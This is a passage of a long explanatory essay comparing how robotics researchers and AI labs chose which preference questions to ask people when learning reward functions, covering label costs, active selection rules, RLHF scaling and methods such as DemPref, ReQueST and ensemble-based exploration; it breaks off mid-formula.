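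The Stanford group's highest-scoring questions were often near-copies of one another, and this redundancy was a problem. The 2017 program also picked its highest-scoring pairs without checking how similar they were. But the hybrid rules in *B-Pref* corrected for redundancy and still did worse than plain disagreement or entropy, which counts against redundancy as the main cause, at least on Quadruped. Lee and colleagues did not test this explanation on Atari games, where many clips may look alike.

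The questions may also have gone out of date as the policy changed during training. In Zhou and Bıyık's experiments the trajectories never changed, and choosing the questions clearly helped the ensemble. But this explanation remains a conjecture, because their experiments also differed from the labs' in the selection rule, the tasks and the number of questions, and choosing by disagreement helped on Quadruped even though the policy was changing.

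Finally, the networks may disagree most about strange clips that people can't judge. This can't explain the 2017 ablation, in which a program gave every answer, but it could matter when people answer. Zhou and Bıyık ran one test with labels from crowd workers. All five methods predicted these labels poorly, and none did better with chosen questions than with random ones. They suspect that the workers wanted different things, which a model of a single person's preferences can't capture. The test doesn't rule out another explanation, that the chosen questions were harder to answer.

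## Why did the labs collect more labels instead of choosing fewer?

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues gave one reason, which was that labels already cost so little that collecting fewer would save little. This was true of their Atari games, but a few years later OpenAI's labelers were comparing pieces of text, which took minutes instead of seconds, and the lab still didn't choose its questions by how informative they were. The other explanations are mostly inferences from how the labs worked. The most convincing is that ensemble disagreement had not reliably beaten random selection, and the labs had simpler ways to get more out of each label.

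### What a label cost in 2017

Christiano and colleagues concluded that reducing the number of labels further would bring diminishing returns, because computing already cost about as much as labeling. Training one Atari agent took about a day on a machine with 16 processors and one graphics card (GPU), which cost roughly $25 at a rental price of about $700 a month. The 5,000 labels took about five hours of work, or $36 at the US minimum wage.

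At these prices, a label costs 0.7 cents and a whole run costs $61. A selection rule that halved the number of labels would save $18, and halving the number again would save another $9. With no labels at all, the computing would still cost $25.

Short clips helped keep labels this quick to collect. Christiano and colleagues collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour and colleagues, who had asked about whole trajectories, but used less than ten times as much human time. So Christiano and colleagues had already found a way to save people's time by making each question quicker to answer.

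A lab can pay strangers to answer questions for five hours, but someone teaching their own robot has to answer every question personally and may have to wait for each one. At the 79 seconds per driving question that Bıyık and Sadigh measured, 5,000 questions would mean 110 hours of waiting, and even batches of ten would mean nearly eight hours. The contrast with the labs is an inference, but a fairly safe one given these figures.

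### Text made labels more expensive

The 2017 estimate applies to clips that people could judge in three to five seconds. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained OpenAI's language models to summarise Reddit posts. Labelers first read the summaries without the post and wrote down what they understood. Then they compared two summaries of the post and rated their confidence. The dataset contains 64,832 comparisons, and the training set took "thousands of labeler hours". If that means at least 2,000 hours, each comparison took nearly two minutes, about thirty times as long as in the Atari experiments.

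| | One Atari game, 2017 | Reddit summaries, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | 5,000 | 64,832 |
| Time per label | 3.6 seconds | At least 1.9 minutes |
| Labour at US minimum wage | $36 | At least $14,500 |
| Computing for reinforcement learning | 1 GPU-day | About 320 GPU-days |
| Computing at the 2017 price | $25 | $8,000 |

The dollar figures for 2020 are rough, since OpenAI probably paid its labelers more than the minimum wage and used more expensive GPUs than in 2017. On these figures, labor and computing still cost roughly the same, so the 2017 argument holds in relative terms. But halving the number of labels in 2020 would have saved at least a thousand hours of work. Stiennon and colleagues wanted to compare their method with one trained on summaries written by labelers, but collecting enough good ones would have cost too much.

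Selection would not have needed too much computing either. The 2017 program kept a tenth of its candidate pairs. To match that, OpenAI could have generated five summaries of each post, which make ten possible pairs, and kept one pair. That comes to about 324,000 summaries, a third of the million that the policy wrote during one reinforcement learning run. Measuring disagreement would also have required several reward models, which would have added computing, but not obviously a prohibitive amount. The low price of labels therefore can't fully explain why OpenAI didn't use selection.

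### What the labs chose to label

OpenAI's researchers knew that they could choose which questions to ask labelers. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained a language model to continue a story in a given style, using 5,000 labels per style, and to summarise text, using 60,000 labels per dataset. They sampled responses from the model and sent them to labelers without checking how informative the labels would be. For future work, they recommended collecting labels in large batches and cited several existing methods for batch active learning that would apply.

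Stiennon and colleagues switched to batches the following year, but they didn't adopt active learning. They write that they had no "systematic plan" for which models to sample from and chose what seemed best at the time. Just over half of their comparisons involved only human-written summaries and summaries from the project's two earliest models. About a fifth included a summary from one of the project's later reinforcement learning policies.

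*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI extended the method from summaries to general requests, producing InstructGPT. Forty contractors, hired after a screening test, ranked the model's responses to these requests, called prompts. The reward model's training data covered 33,000 prompts, most of them from customers who had tried an earlier version. The researchers removed near-duplicates and allowed at most 200 prompts per customer. To train the first version, they had asked labelers to write varied prompts.

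These rules choose questions to cover what customers ask, regardless of the reward model's uncertainty. That makes sense for a company that wants to do well on typical requests, because common kinds of request automatically get the most labels. Choosing questions by uncertainty might use many labels on strange requests that hardly anyone makes. Ouyang and colleagues don't give this as a reason for avoiding active selection, so it is an inference.

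Anthropic let its labelers decide what to ask the model. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers hold open-ended conversations with a model and choose between two replies at each turn. Some asked for help with ordinary tasks and picked the more helpful reply. Others tried to provoke harmful replies and picked the more harmful one. A labeler who searches for a model's weak points does part of what a selection rule would do, and may also find mistakes that an ensemble would miss because all of its networks make them.

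### Simpler ways to get more from a label

Labelers comparing text spend much of their time reading the prompt, so Ziegler and colleagues showed them four responses per prompt and asked for the best. A choice among four options can carry up to 2 bits of information, twice as much as a choice between two. A full ranking of four can carry up to 4.6 bits, because there are 24 possible orders, and it settles six pairs. If the InstructGPT labelers ranked four responses per prompt, as in the paper's diagram of the method, 33,000 prompts would have produced almost 200,000 comparisons. The comparisons within one ranking overlap, so they provide less information than 200,000 separate answers would, but no program had to calculate which comparisons to ask for.

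The labs could also choose which model wrote the responses. Christiano and colleagues got poor results when they collected all the labels at the start of training, and Ziegler and colleagues tested whether the same held for text. They compared two summarisers trained on 60,000 labels each. People labelled only the original model's summaries for the first, but kept labelling new summaries for the second as it changed during training. Judges preferred the second on 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles. Collecting labels throughout training made almost no difference on the style tasks. Ziegler and colleagues warn that results vary a lot between training runs, so the gap on summaries may be partly noise.

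Bai and colleagues found stronger evidence. They collected data first from their initial models, then from models whose replies an early reward model had filtered, and finally from models they retrained about once a week on new labels. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the models trained with weekly updates, and a controlled comparison with the same amount of data supported the same conclusion.

When the labs collected new labels on the latest policy's output, they were choosing what to ask, and the choice improved results without increasing the number of labels. This counts against the idea that they simply preferred quantity. But labeling the latest policy's output doesn't determine which of its responses to ask about, so a lab could also select among them by uncertainty.

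*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that reports a more than tenfold saving in simulated labels, notes that shorter gaps between rounds of collection bring larger gains. But if a lab trains a new reward model and policy from scratch in every round, the computing soon becomes a burden.

### Many people at once

Contractors can work in parallel, and Ziegler and colleagues' system tried to keep at least 1,000 questions waiting for them at all times, so the labs couldn't copy the 2017 Berkeley procedure, which asks one question at a time. But parallel work doesn't explain why they filled their batches without looking for informative questions, since the Stanford group had already shown how to choose several at once.

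Engineering difficulties are a better explanation, and Ziegler and colleagues describe some of them. Their system collected labels, trained the reward model and trained the policy at the same time. A bug in any of these could ruin the whole run, and the parts were hard to test separately. Quality control was also harder, because by the time the labelling company noticed that someone was giving poor answers, some of them had already been used to train the reward model.

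They give these as reasons for collecting labels in batches, and don't mention query selection. But picking questions with the current reward model adds another link between the parts of the system, so mistakes in the labels would affect later questions as well as the reward. A researcher who had spent months debugging such a system might reasonably want it simpler, especially without good evidence that selection would help.

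A lab also has to spend money finding reliable labelers before it gets any useful answers. Ziegler and colleagues report that in a short training run, finding good workers can easily take more effort than the labeling itself, though a lab can spread this effort over several tasks. Stiennon and colleagues gave labelers paid training, answered their questions in a chat room and held office hours. Once a lab has paid for this, another thousand labels from the same people are relatively cheap, and selection saves money only on these additional labels.

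### One standard for everyone

Robots and chatbots also differ in whose preferences they are meant to learn. A household robot may need to learn how one person likes things done, which only that person can tell it. Stiennon and colleagues defined a good summary by their own judgement and trained the labelers to agree with them. Ouyang and colleagues say that InstructGPT follows the preferences of a specific group, mostly the labelers and the researchers. Labelers who had contributed no training data liked its responses about as often as those who had.

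With a shared standard, any trained labeler can answer any question, and each answer can improve the model for every user. If a model takes 2,000 hours of labeling and has a million users, that is about seven seconds per user. A robot owner's answers may help only one household. This difference makes large collections much easier for the labs to justify, though none of their researchers give it as their reason for collecting more labels.

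The labels have to reflect the right standard, though. Ziegler and colleagues' summariser learned to copy. After 60,000 labels, 71% of the sentences in its Reddit summaries and 98% of those in its news summaries came straight from the source. The labelers had instructions to penalise mistakes but not copying, and copied sentences are usually accurate. Some labelers may also have checked for copying as a quick test of accuracy. The researchers concluded that data quality was limiting their progress. Better-chosen questions might only have taught the reward model the wrong standard sooner.

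People who share a standard still disagree. In the 2020 summary data, labelers agreed with each other 72% of the time. Taking the majority answer of three labelers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, but Stiennon and colleagues usually collected only one answer per comparison so that they could get through as many comparisons as possible.

A rough calculation supports that decision, if we treat the researchers' choice as correct and the labelers' mistakes as random. One person's answer, which is right 72% of the time, carries at most 0.15 bits, so three people answering different questions would provide up to 0.44 bits. If they all answered the same question, their combined answer would be right 77% of the time and carry at most 0.22 bits. Stiennon and colleagues also found that throwing out labels generally made the reward model less accurate, even when labelers had marked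 those answers as uncertain.

The choice of question still matters when answers are noisy. Agreement was about 85% when the best labelers compared a model's summary with a human-written one, and about 65% when the weakest compared two summaries from the same reinforcement learning policy. By the same calculation, an answer carries up to 0.39 bits in the first case and 0.07 in the second. Part of the gap comes from the labelers' skill, but the researchers also agreed with one another less often on the harder pairs. When labs keep asking about their newest policy, they get the most relevant comparisons, but these are also among the hardest to answer. A rule such as information gain could help find the easier ones.

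### Learned features and pretrained models

Sadigh listed five features for driving, but nobody can write such a list for good answers to every kind of request. The labs instead use the features that a language model learns during pretraining, by predicting the next word in a very large collection of text.

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, write the resulting reward as

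r(x, y) = η·φ(x, y),

where x is the prompt, y is the response, φ is a list of numbers that the language model computes from both, and η is a list of weights. For two responses to the same prompt, the difference in reward is η multiplied by the difference in features. This has the same form as w·ψ in the driving task. But there are 4,096 features for the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, Meta's language model, and 12,288 for OpenAI's GPT-3. In practice, labs usually adjust the whole network during reward training, so the features change too.

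Pretraining lets a reward model learn more from each answer, even though a model with thousands of weights might seem to need more answers than one with five. In Ziegler and colleagues' style tasks, a policy trained on 20,000 labels beat one trained on 5,000 only 52% of the time for cheerful writing and 53% for vivid description. They suggest that these tasks need so little data because language models have already learned a lot about sentiment. A reward model that Stiennon and colleagues trained only on Reddit summaries agreed with labelers' choices between summaries of news articles 66.5% of the time, almost as often as the labelers agreed with one another.

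This weakens the case for selecting questions on easy tasks. If 5,000 unselected labels work nearly as well as 20,000, a selection rule can save at most those 5,000. An untrained Atari network has to learn from scratch what matters on the screen, so choosing questions well could in principle save more labels there.

A lab that uses learned features can still select its questions. It could freeze the features φ and keep a belief over the weights η alone. This would bring back the simple mathematics of a linear reward, though with thousands of weights the calculation would need approximations. Learned features therefore help to explain why the labs needed different methods from the roboticists, but not why they went without a selection rule for so long.

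### Did more labels keep helping?

Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons. Each doubling of the data raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, so eight times as many labels added only about three points. Doubling the model's size added about 1.8 points.

Selection may also have attracted little interest because it would have raised accuracy only slightly. If a selection rule made each label as useful as two random ones, a lab could keep the same accuracy with half the labelling hours, but a lab that spent the same amount on labels would gain only 1.1 points of accuracy. A researcher trying to build the best possible model would have gained more from using a larger model. This is an inference from the scaling results, and it assumes that a good selection rule would act like extra random data.

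In *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024), Hou, Du and colleagues at Tsinghua University and the Chinese company Zhipu AI tested the effect of increasing each ingredient of RLHF separately, mainly using a model with 9 billion parameters. As the policy trained on more than 200,000 prompts during reinforcement learning, its predicted reward kept rising, but its scores on mathematics and programming tests improved quickly and then levelled off. Hou and colleagues suspect that errors in the reward model are part of the reason.

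More data for the reward model did help. One study used 11,000 mathematics questions and varied both the number of questions and the number of solutions to each. Each reward model was tested by having it pick the best of 4 or 64 answers to new questions, and its picks improved almost in proportion to the number of questions in its training data. For the same total amount of data, many questions with a few solutions each worked better than fewer questions with many solutions. So the choice of questions mattered even in a study of scale, although the aim was variety, not finding questions the model was uncertain about.

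Asghari and colleagues overstate this work's findings when they cite it as evidence that much more preference data brings only insignificant gains. The small gains came from extra prompts for the policy, which require no new human labels. The experiment on reward data used mathematics problems, whose solutions are either right or wrong, so it doesn't show how quickly people's preferences stop being informative.

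Hou and colleagues found that policies did better on AlignBench, a test of chat quality in Chinese, with a reward model of 9 billion parameters than with one of 32 billion. They suggest that the larger model may have fitted the noise in people's preference labels. If so, a lab can't count on scale alone to produce a better model.

*Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports a similar problem with policy prompts. When the researchers increased the share of newly collected prompts they used from 10% to 20% or 50%, overall performance fell noticeably. They take this as a sign that good prompts are scarce. Both results suggest that more data alone is not enough, but they support choosing better prompts for the policy rather than choosing which responses people should compare.

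### Labels without people

A lab also needs fewer human labels if a model answers some of the questions. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) kept human labels for helpfulness but used AI feedback for harmlessness, which crowdworkers had previously judged. A label from a model takes only computing time, so the lab has much less reason to ration questions if the model's judgements are good enough. People still have to answer the questions on which nobody trusts the model, and choosing those questions well could remain useful.

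Liu and colleagues' survey gives some idea of common practice in 2026. They still describe human comparisons, a reward model and reinforcement learning as the standard sequence. They treat AI feedback and rewards that a program can verify, such as whether a mathematics answer is correct, as extensions. Verifiable rewards need no preference labels, but they don't work for questions of taste.

Asghari and colleagues combined different kinds of label in their experiments. They took about 200,000 prompts from a collection that Google routinely uses to train models after pretraining, and put them in random order. A reward model built on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro then took the place of human raters. It had learned from people's choices, so its judgements still came from human labels, but with one set of those labels it could answer any number of new questions.

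### What the papers set out to show

The two fields may also reward different results, though this is only an inference from what researchers present as their main achievements. Bıyık and Sadigh list a faster algorithm and the trade-off between the number of questions and the time needed to generate them. A robotics paper of this kind succeeds if the robot learns the same thing from fewer questions. Christiano and colleagues say their key contribution was scaling human feedback up to deep reinforcement learning. Ouyang and colleagues lead with the finding that people preferred the responses of a small InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, which had over 100 times as many parameters. Using half as many labels would have lowered the cost of that result without making it much more impressive.

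This is easy to overstate, because Christiano and colleagues also wanted to ask few questions. They would have had good reason to keep a selection rule that clearly worked, since it would have strengthened their paper.

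## Did the two groups build on each other's work?

The two groups built little on each other's work, at least in the first few years. Both drew on the same earlier research about learning from preferences. After that, the roboticists cited the labs more often than the labs cited them, but mostly borrowed software and test tasks rather than ways of learning a reward. The two lines of work came closest at the end of 2019, when researchers from Berkeley and DeepMind worked together on *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019).

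| Paper | Where | Citations to the other line |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | OpenAI and DeepMind | A Berkeley framework that Dragan co-authored, but not the Berkeley method |
| Sadigh's thesis, 2017 | Berkeley | A 2016 paper on AI safety by Amodei, Christiano and others, but not their method |
| Bıyık and Sadigh, 2018 | Stanford | The 2017 lab method |
| Ibarz and colleagues, 2018 | DeepMind and OpenAI | Neither the Berkeley nor the Stanford method |
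| Palan and colleagues, 2019 | Stanford | Ibarz, but not the 2017 lab method |
| Reddy and colleagues, 2019 | Berkeley and DeepMind | Both lines |

### A shared reading list

The lab paper came out in June 2017 and the Berkeley paper in July, so neither group had much chance to read the other's work before finishing its own.

The two groups cited many of the same earlier papers, though. The lab paper and Sadigh's thesis both cite the methods of Akrour, Wilson and Daniel. Both also cite a general framework for reinforcement learning from preferences, a version that needs no model of the environment, and a method for teaching a dialogue system. However, Sadigh and colleagues say that they build on label ranking, a branch of machine learning that learns to put categories in order, often from pairwise comparisons. Christiano and colleagues describe the work they build on almost entirely in terms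 of reinforcement learning.

Both also cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the 2016 paper by Amodei, Christiano and others. The lab group cites it to explain why a policy trained on a faulty reward may behave bizarrely. Sadigh cites it in her closing chapter, on the open challenges of building safe systems that interact with people. So she knew about the lab researchers' concerns, even if she had not seen their method.

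### A game between a person and a robot

Christiano and colleagues write that their work could be seen as an instance of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a framework that Hadfield-Menell, Russell, Abbeel and Dragan introduced at Berkeley in 2016.

CIRL treats teaching a machine as a game in which a person and a robot act in the same environment. Both get the same score, which comes from the person's reward function, but only the person knows that function. The robot therefore does best by finding out what the person wants, and the person does best by making this easy to work out.

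In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, the robot watches an expert who acts as if nobody were learning from them. A driver who cares mainly about keeping their distance from other cars doesn't reveal this on an empty road. In the cooperative game, the driver has a reason to find another car and visibly hang back from it, to teach the robot this preference.

In the lab's version of the CIRL game, the person can only state a preference between two clips. The program picks those clips by a rough measure of disagreement, and the policy maximises the current estimate of the reward as if it were correct. A good player would allow for its own uncertainty, both when it acts and when it asks. CIRL therefore gave the lab group a way to describe their method, but none of the method's parts seem to come from it.

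Sadigh's thesis also models driving as a game between a person and a robot, but in her version each has a separate reward function and doesn't know the other's. That game is too hard to solve directly, so she assumes that the car picks a plan and the human driver responds to it as well as possible. Such a car can learn about people by acting, for example by edging into the next lane to see whether the driver there slows down. Dragan worked on this research and sat on Sadigh's thesis committee, yet the thesis doesn't cite CIRL, Dragan's own framework, which appeared in the labs' paper that same summer of 2017. A researcher's name on two pieces of work is therefore not enough to infer that an idea passed between them.

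### What the Stanford paper took from the labs

Bıyık and Sadigh cite the lab paper for the familiar point that people's answers are noisy. They also cite it on the choice of questions, noting that earlier work had selected queries by the variance of reward estimates, but that deep reinforcement learning can increase the number of queries required.

This is partly fair, since the lab's robot tasks took several times as many answers as Bıyık and Sadigh's, but the lab's program had far more to learn. Bıyık and Sadigh also don't mention that the variance rule sometimes did worse than random selection, which was arguably the more important finding for anyone designing a selection rule.

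Both papers cite a 2016 workshop paper by Krueger, Leike, Evans and Salvatier, *Active Reinforcement Learning: Observing Rewards at a Cost*. It studies an agent that incurs a cost whenever it observes its reward, and so must decide when observing is worthwhile. The lab group had close ties to this work, since Leike also co-authored the lab paper and Evans read a draft of it.

The two papers even cite Krueger for the same phrase, "the expected value of information of the query". Christiano and colleagues consider this the ideal way to choose questions but leave it to future work. Bıyık and Sadigh say that volume removal is based on it. The matching wording suggests that Bıyık and Sadigh found the reference through the lab paper, though this is a guess. Volume removal can't have come from Krueger, because Sadigh had already developed it without citing that work. It also doesn't measure the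 value of information, because it ignores how much an answer would improve the robot's behaviour.

The labs' influence on the Stanford group is easier to see in the group's tools. Three of Bıyık and Sadigh's simulated tasks (the lunar lander, Mountain Car and the swimming robot) come from OpenAI Gym, OpenAI's published collection of test tasks. Palan and colleagues also used Gym tasks, then trained their robot with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm from OpenAI, using OpenAI's code. But the rewards that PPO maximised came from the Stanford group's own methods.

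### Two ways of adding demonstrations

In 2018 and 2019, both groups tried starting with demonstrations and refining the result with comparisons. The idea was the same and the lab paper came first, so this is a good place to check whether the robotics work borrowed from it.

Ibarz and colleagues had two complaints about comparisons. A policy that starts at random rarely reaches interesting situations, so people end up comparing clips that have little to teach. Comparisons are also slow, providing only a few hundred bits per person per hour. So the group used recordings of an expert game tester playing nine Atari games:

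1. The program first trains the policy to imitate the expert. The policy estimates the long-term value of each possible action, and training pushes the expert's action above the others by a set margin.
2. The program then learns from comparisons much as the 2017 system did, but the recordings stay in the policy's training data throughout.
3. As an option, the program pairs each clip in the first batch with a random clip from the recordings and marks the expert's as better, without asking anyone. A first batch of 500 comparisons produces 1,000 extra labels this way.

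The first two steps use the demonstrations to train the policy, and only the optional third step uses them to learn the reward.

Demonstrations helped greatly on four games. On two of these, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the policy made no progress from comparisons alone. On Qbert, 1,100 labels with demonstrations worked better than 6,800 without. Demonstrations made no significant difference on most of the other games, and they hurt performance on Enduro, where the expert played rather badly. Ibarz and colleagues found that demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given performance level.

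They measured human time by the number of labels, which leaves out the time the expert spent playing. This probably doesn't change the conclusion, because the BeamRider recordings total about 43 minutes of play, while 3,400 labels, half the full number, would take about three to five hours at the 2017 contractors' speed. But an expert player may be harder to find than a labeler.

The other caveat is that a program with access to the true score gave most of the labels. When contractors gave the labels, the results were similar on most games but clearly worse on Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. The contractors tended to prefer clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction, which sometimes trapped it in repetitive behaviour instead of encouraging it to explore. The same habit of rewarding partial progress had made human labels very useful on Enduro in 2017.

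Palan and colleagues called their method DemPref. It uses demonstrations to learn the reward from the start, by assuming that people are more likely to give a demonstration the higher its reward:

P(demonstration | w) ∝ exp(β w·Φ(demonstration)).

β sets how much weight the program gives the demonstration. Palan and colleagues set it to 0.1 because people often struggle to control a robot arm; the corresponding number in their model of comparisons is 5. Suppose someone demonstrates a drive with a speed feature of 10 and a distance feature of 4. Before the demonstration, the program assigns a probability of one third to each of the three drivers from the first section, who value speed only, both features, or distance only. Afterwards, the probabilities are 0.40, 0.37 and 0.22. This shift towards speed is small enough that later answers can easily reverse it.

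The update is cruder than it looks, because it leaves out a normalising term that depends on the weights. It therefore favours weights that give the demonstration a high reward, even if they give every other trajectory a high reward too. If all the possible drives are fast, a fast demonstration is no evidence that the person likes speed, but DemPref still shifts towards weights that reward speed.

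The program then chooses comparisons by volume removal, starting from this belief. In a fuller version, which Palan and colleagues call iterated correction, the demonstration also becomes one of the options. The program generates two new trajectories, the person ranks all three, and the trajectory ranked highest takes the demonstration's place in the next question. Ranking three options can provide up to 2.6 bits of information.

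In simulations, the basic version of DemPref, starting from one demonstration, learned as much from 10 questions as the 2017 Berkeley method did from 30 on driving, 35 on the lunar lander and 20 on a task where a robot arm reaches for a target. Iterated correction improved on this, especially when the demonstration was poor. On the reaching task, three demonstrations worked less well than one, which Palan and colleagues attributed to their lower quality. The demonstrations all came from a program that knew the true weights, so they may have been better than most people would provide.

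Palan and colleagues also had 15 people train a real arm to reach a target while avoiding a block and staying close to the table. Each person trained it once with five demonstrations and once with DemPref, using one demonstration and 15 comparisons but no iterated correction. The participants thought the robot did the task better after DemPref, and they preferred to train it that way (p = 0.02 for both). They didn't find DemPref significantly easier to use, perhaps because of the wait for each question. When trained only on demonstrations, the arm had often learned to put so much weight on avoiding the block that it made no attempt to reach the target.

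This is good evidence that adding comparisons to demonstrations works better than using demonstrations alone. But nobody trained the arm with comparisons alone, so only the simulations support the claim that a demonstration reduces the number of questions needed.

Palan and colleagues knew about the Atari work and explained why they took a different approach. They needed to save data on a physical robot, and they wanted to learn each user's preferences, whereas they described the Atari reward as collective. They took the first stage of DemPref from an older method called Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning and the second from work at Berkeley. Nothing in DemPref appears to come from Ibarz and colleagues.

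The closest resemblance is between iterated correction and the automatic labels, since both compare new behaviour with a demonstration. But the Atari program always labels the demonstration as better. This hurt its performance on Breakout, where the expert never used the trick of tunnelling behind the wall. In DemPref, the person can rank a new trajectory above their own demonstration.

### Building questions for a neural network

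Reddy and colleagues came much closer to combining the two approaches. Their method, ReQueST, trains a neural network to predict rewards, as the labs did, but it builds its questions from scratch, as the 2017 Berkeley method did. The Berkeley program needed to know the simulator's equations. ReQueST learns its own model of the environment by first watching what happens when an agent acts at random. It then searches for the trajectory τ that maximises

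J(τ) + λ log p(τ),

where J measures how useful the user's feedback on the trajectory would be, p is how likely the trajectory is according to the learned model, and λ sets how much realism matters. If λ is too low, the program may build trajectories that make no sense to a person.

ReQueST builds four kinds of trajectory in turn. The first is one on which an ensemble of reward models disagrees. The second has a very high predicted reward, so that if the models have learned to reward something bad, the user can correct them before any agent acts on it. The third has a very low predicted reward and gives the models examples of danger. The fourth is unlike anything the user has labelled. The user marks each step as good, neutral or unsafe rather than comparing trajectories, although Reddy and colleagues say that comparisons would work in principle.

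Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST with simulated users, against a baseline adapted from Christiano and colleagues. The baseline's queries could only cover what the current policy did in the training environment. In a navigation task with a trap, ReQueST learned to recognise every unsafe state and its agent never fell in, while the baseline learned to recognise none and its agent failed 75% of the time. But the researchers had deliberately started the agent far from the trap during training and close to it in the test, so the baseline's queries had little chance of including the trap.

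A car-racing game gives a fairer comparison, because training and testing started in the same way. ReQueST beat the baseline there too. It also beat a version that drew trajectories at random from the same learned model, so the improvement didn't come only from generating trajectories with a model. ReQueST did best in this game when it was limited to trajectories that were physically possible according to the model. The baseline didn't use the 2017 disagreement rule, so these results don't show whether ReQueST chooses trajectories better than that rule would.

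Reddy and colleagues list the 2017 Berkeley paper and Bıyık and Sadigh's paper among the closest prior work, but they credit the idea of building questions to other sources, including methods for planning trajectories and for visualising what neural networks detect. Calling ReQueST a continuation of the Berkeley algorithm would overstate the link, though Dragan's involvement makes some influence likely.

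ReQueST measures disagreement by how far each network's prediction is from the ensemble's average, using a standard measure called the KL divergence. Averaged over the networks, this is the same formula as the information gain that the Stanford group adopted in 2019, with networks in place of sampled weights. Reddy and colleagues don't seem to have noticed the match, since they mention mutual information, which is another name for information gain, as an alternative they did not test.

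### People and money

With ReQueST, the two groups shared staff as well as ideas. Reddy, who was at Berkeley, did the work during an internship at DeepMind. Two of his co-authors there, Legg and Leike, had also worked on the 2017 lab paper and the Atari demonstrations.

Volume removal also moved from Berkeley to Stanford with Sadigh. Nicholas Landolfi, whom she thanks in her thesis for his help with the research, later co-authored DemPref, which uses volume removal with the same clipped function she had introduced at Berkeley. Their careers explain how the method moved, but the evidence that it did is the shared formula and the citation beside it.

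The two groups had different sources of funding. Bıyık and Sadigh acknowledge a grant from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that funds work on AI safety, and support from Toyota Research Institute, the carmaker's research arm, as do Palan and colleagues. Christiano and colleagues thank OpenAI and DeepMind. The Future of Life Institute grant suggests that the Stanford work appealed to people who worried about the same problems as the lab researchers, but it doesn't show that either group used the other's methods.

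Later borrowing is easier to find, and it was mostly the universities borrowing from the labs. PEBBLE, which Abbeel co-authored at Berkeley in 2021, followed the general design of the 2017 lab system. By 2026 Bıyık was also fitting neural networks to people's comparisons, and he used an ensemble like the labs' as one of his baselines.

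## Does choosing questions by uncertainty pay off for language models?

Choosing questions by uncertainty can reduce the number of labels needed, but most of the evidence comes from simulated raters, and several selection rules have done no better than random choice. Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind achieved the largest reduction: with fewer than 20,000 labels, their system matched a model trained on 200,000 labels about the original model's responses. It picks questions by ensemble disagreement, the rule Christiano and colleagues tried in 2017 with mixed results, but uses 100 versions of the reward model instead of three.

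### A trial run with a fixed language model

Several of the same researchers had tested the idea two years earlier. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) left the language model, Gemini Nano, unchanged and trained only a reward model. For each prompt, Gemini Nano wrote 100 responses, a selection rule picked two, and a simulated rater chose between them. To test the reward model, they used it to pick the best of 100 responses to each new prompt and measured how often the rater would prefer that response to an ordinary one.

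They compared four rules:

- Passive exploration takes two responses at random.
- Boltzmann exploration favours responses with a high estimated reward and ignores uncertainty.
- Infomax picks the pair on which an ensemble of ten small networks disagrees most, as in 2017.
- Double Thompson sampling draws one of the ten networks at random and takes the response to which that network gives the highest reward. It then draws again until it finds a different response.

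Double Thompson sampling did best. It matched passive exploration's result from 30,000 labels with about a tenth as many. Infomax did very well at first but later fell far behind. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that it kept collecting information that would not help find good responses, such as which of two bad responses is worse. Wilde and colleagues had raised a similar objection in robotics.

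The uncertainty estimates did matter. For one test prompt, the simulated rater preferred the first of two responses 57.5% of the time. The reward model trained by Boltzmann exploration ended up ranking the second higher. The ensemble also ranked the second higher at times, but its range of plausible predictions always included the right answer, and by the end of training it ranked the first higher.

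Asghari and colleagues went back to the disagreement rule without explaining why. The rule may waste fewer questions in their system because the policy improves during training and the program chooses from 16 responses instead of 100, which leaves fewer bad responses to ask about.

### From sixteen responses to one question

In the 2026 system, the policy is a version of Gemma, Google's family of open models, with 9 billion parameters. The reward model starts from the same network. Training repeats four steps:

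1. The policy writes 16 responses to each of 64 prompts. It picks each token (a word or part of a word) from the five likeliest, which makes the responses more varied.
2. For each prompt, 100 versions of the reward model predict the rater's choice on all 120 possible pairs of responses.
3. The program sends the rater the pair whose predictions have the highest variance.
4. The 64 answers update the reward model, which then updates the policy, and the next batch begins.

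The 100 versions share one large network, so they need much less compute than 100 separate reward models. Each version adds to the main reward estimate the outputs of two small networks, one with fixed random weights and one trained on the labels. Together, the small networks increase the number of parameters by well under 5%. This solves much of the practical problem Ibarz and colleagues had in 2018, when their ensemble slowed down the updates.

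The untrained networks keep the versions' predictions from converging too soon. Suppose the main estimate puts response A ahead of B by 0.5. In one version the untrained network adds 1 to this difference, so the version predicts that the rater will pick A 82% of the time. In another it subtracts 1, and the prediction is 38%. As labels on similar pairs come in, the trainable network in each version learns to cancel the random contribution, and the predictions move together. On unfamiliar pairs the random contribution remains, so the predictions still differ.

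In an example from Asghari and colleagues, the prompt asks whether a comment about water-rich foods is positive or negative. The pair of answers with the highest variance was "positive" and "Neutral." The pair with the lowest was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and choosing between those two would reveal little more than a preference about wording.

The program selects only among responses to the same prompt. It takes the prompts in random order and asks one question about each. This keeps the questions representative of the prompt collection, but the program also asks about prompts whose 16 responses are all equally good. Asghari and colleagues suggest that future work select the prompts too.

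### The nudge that prevents collapse

To update the policy, the program compares a response Y with another response Y′ and computes

signal = p − 1/2,

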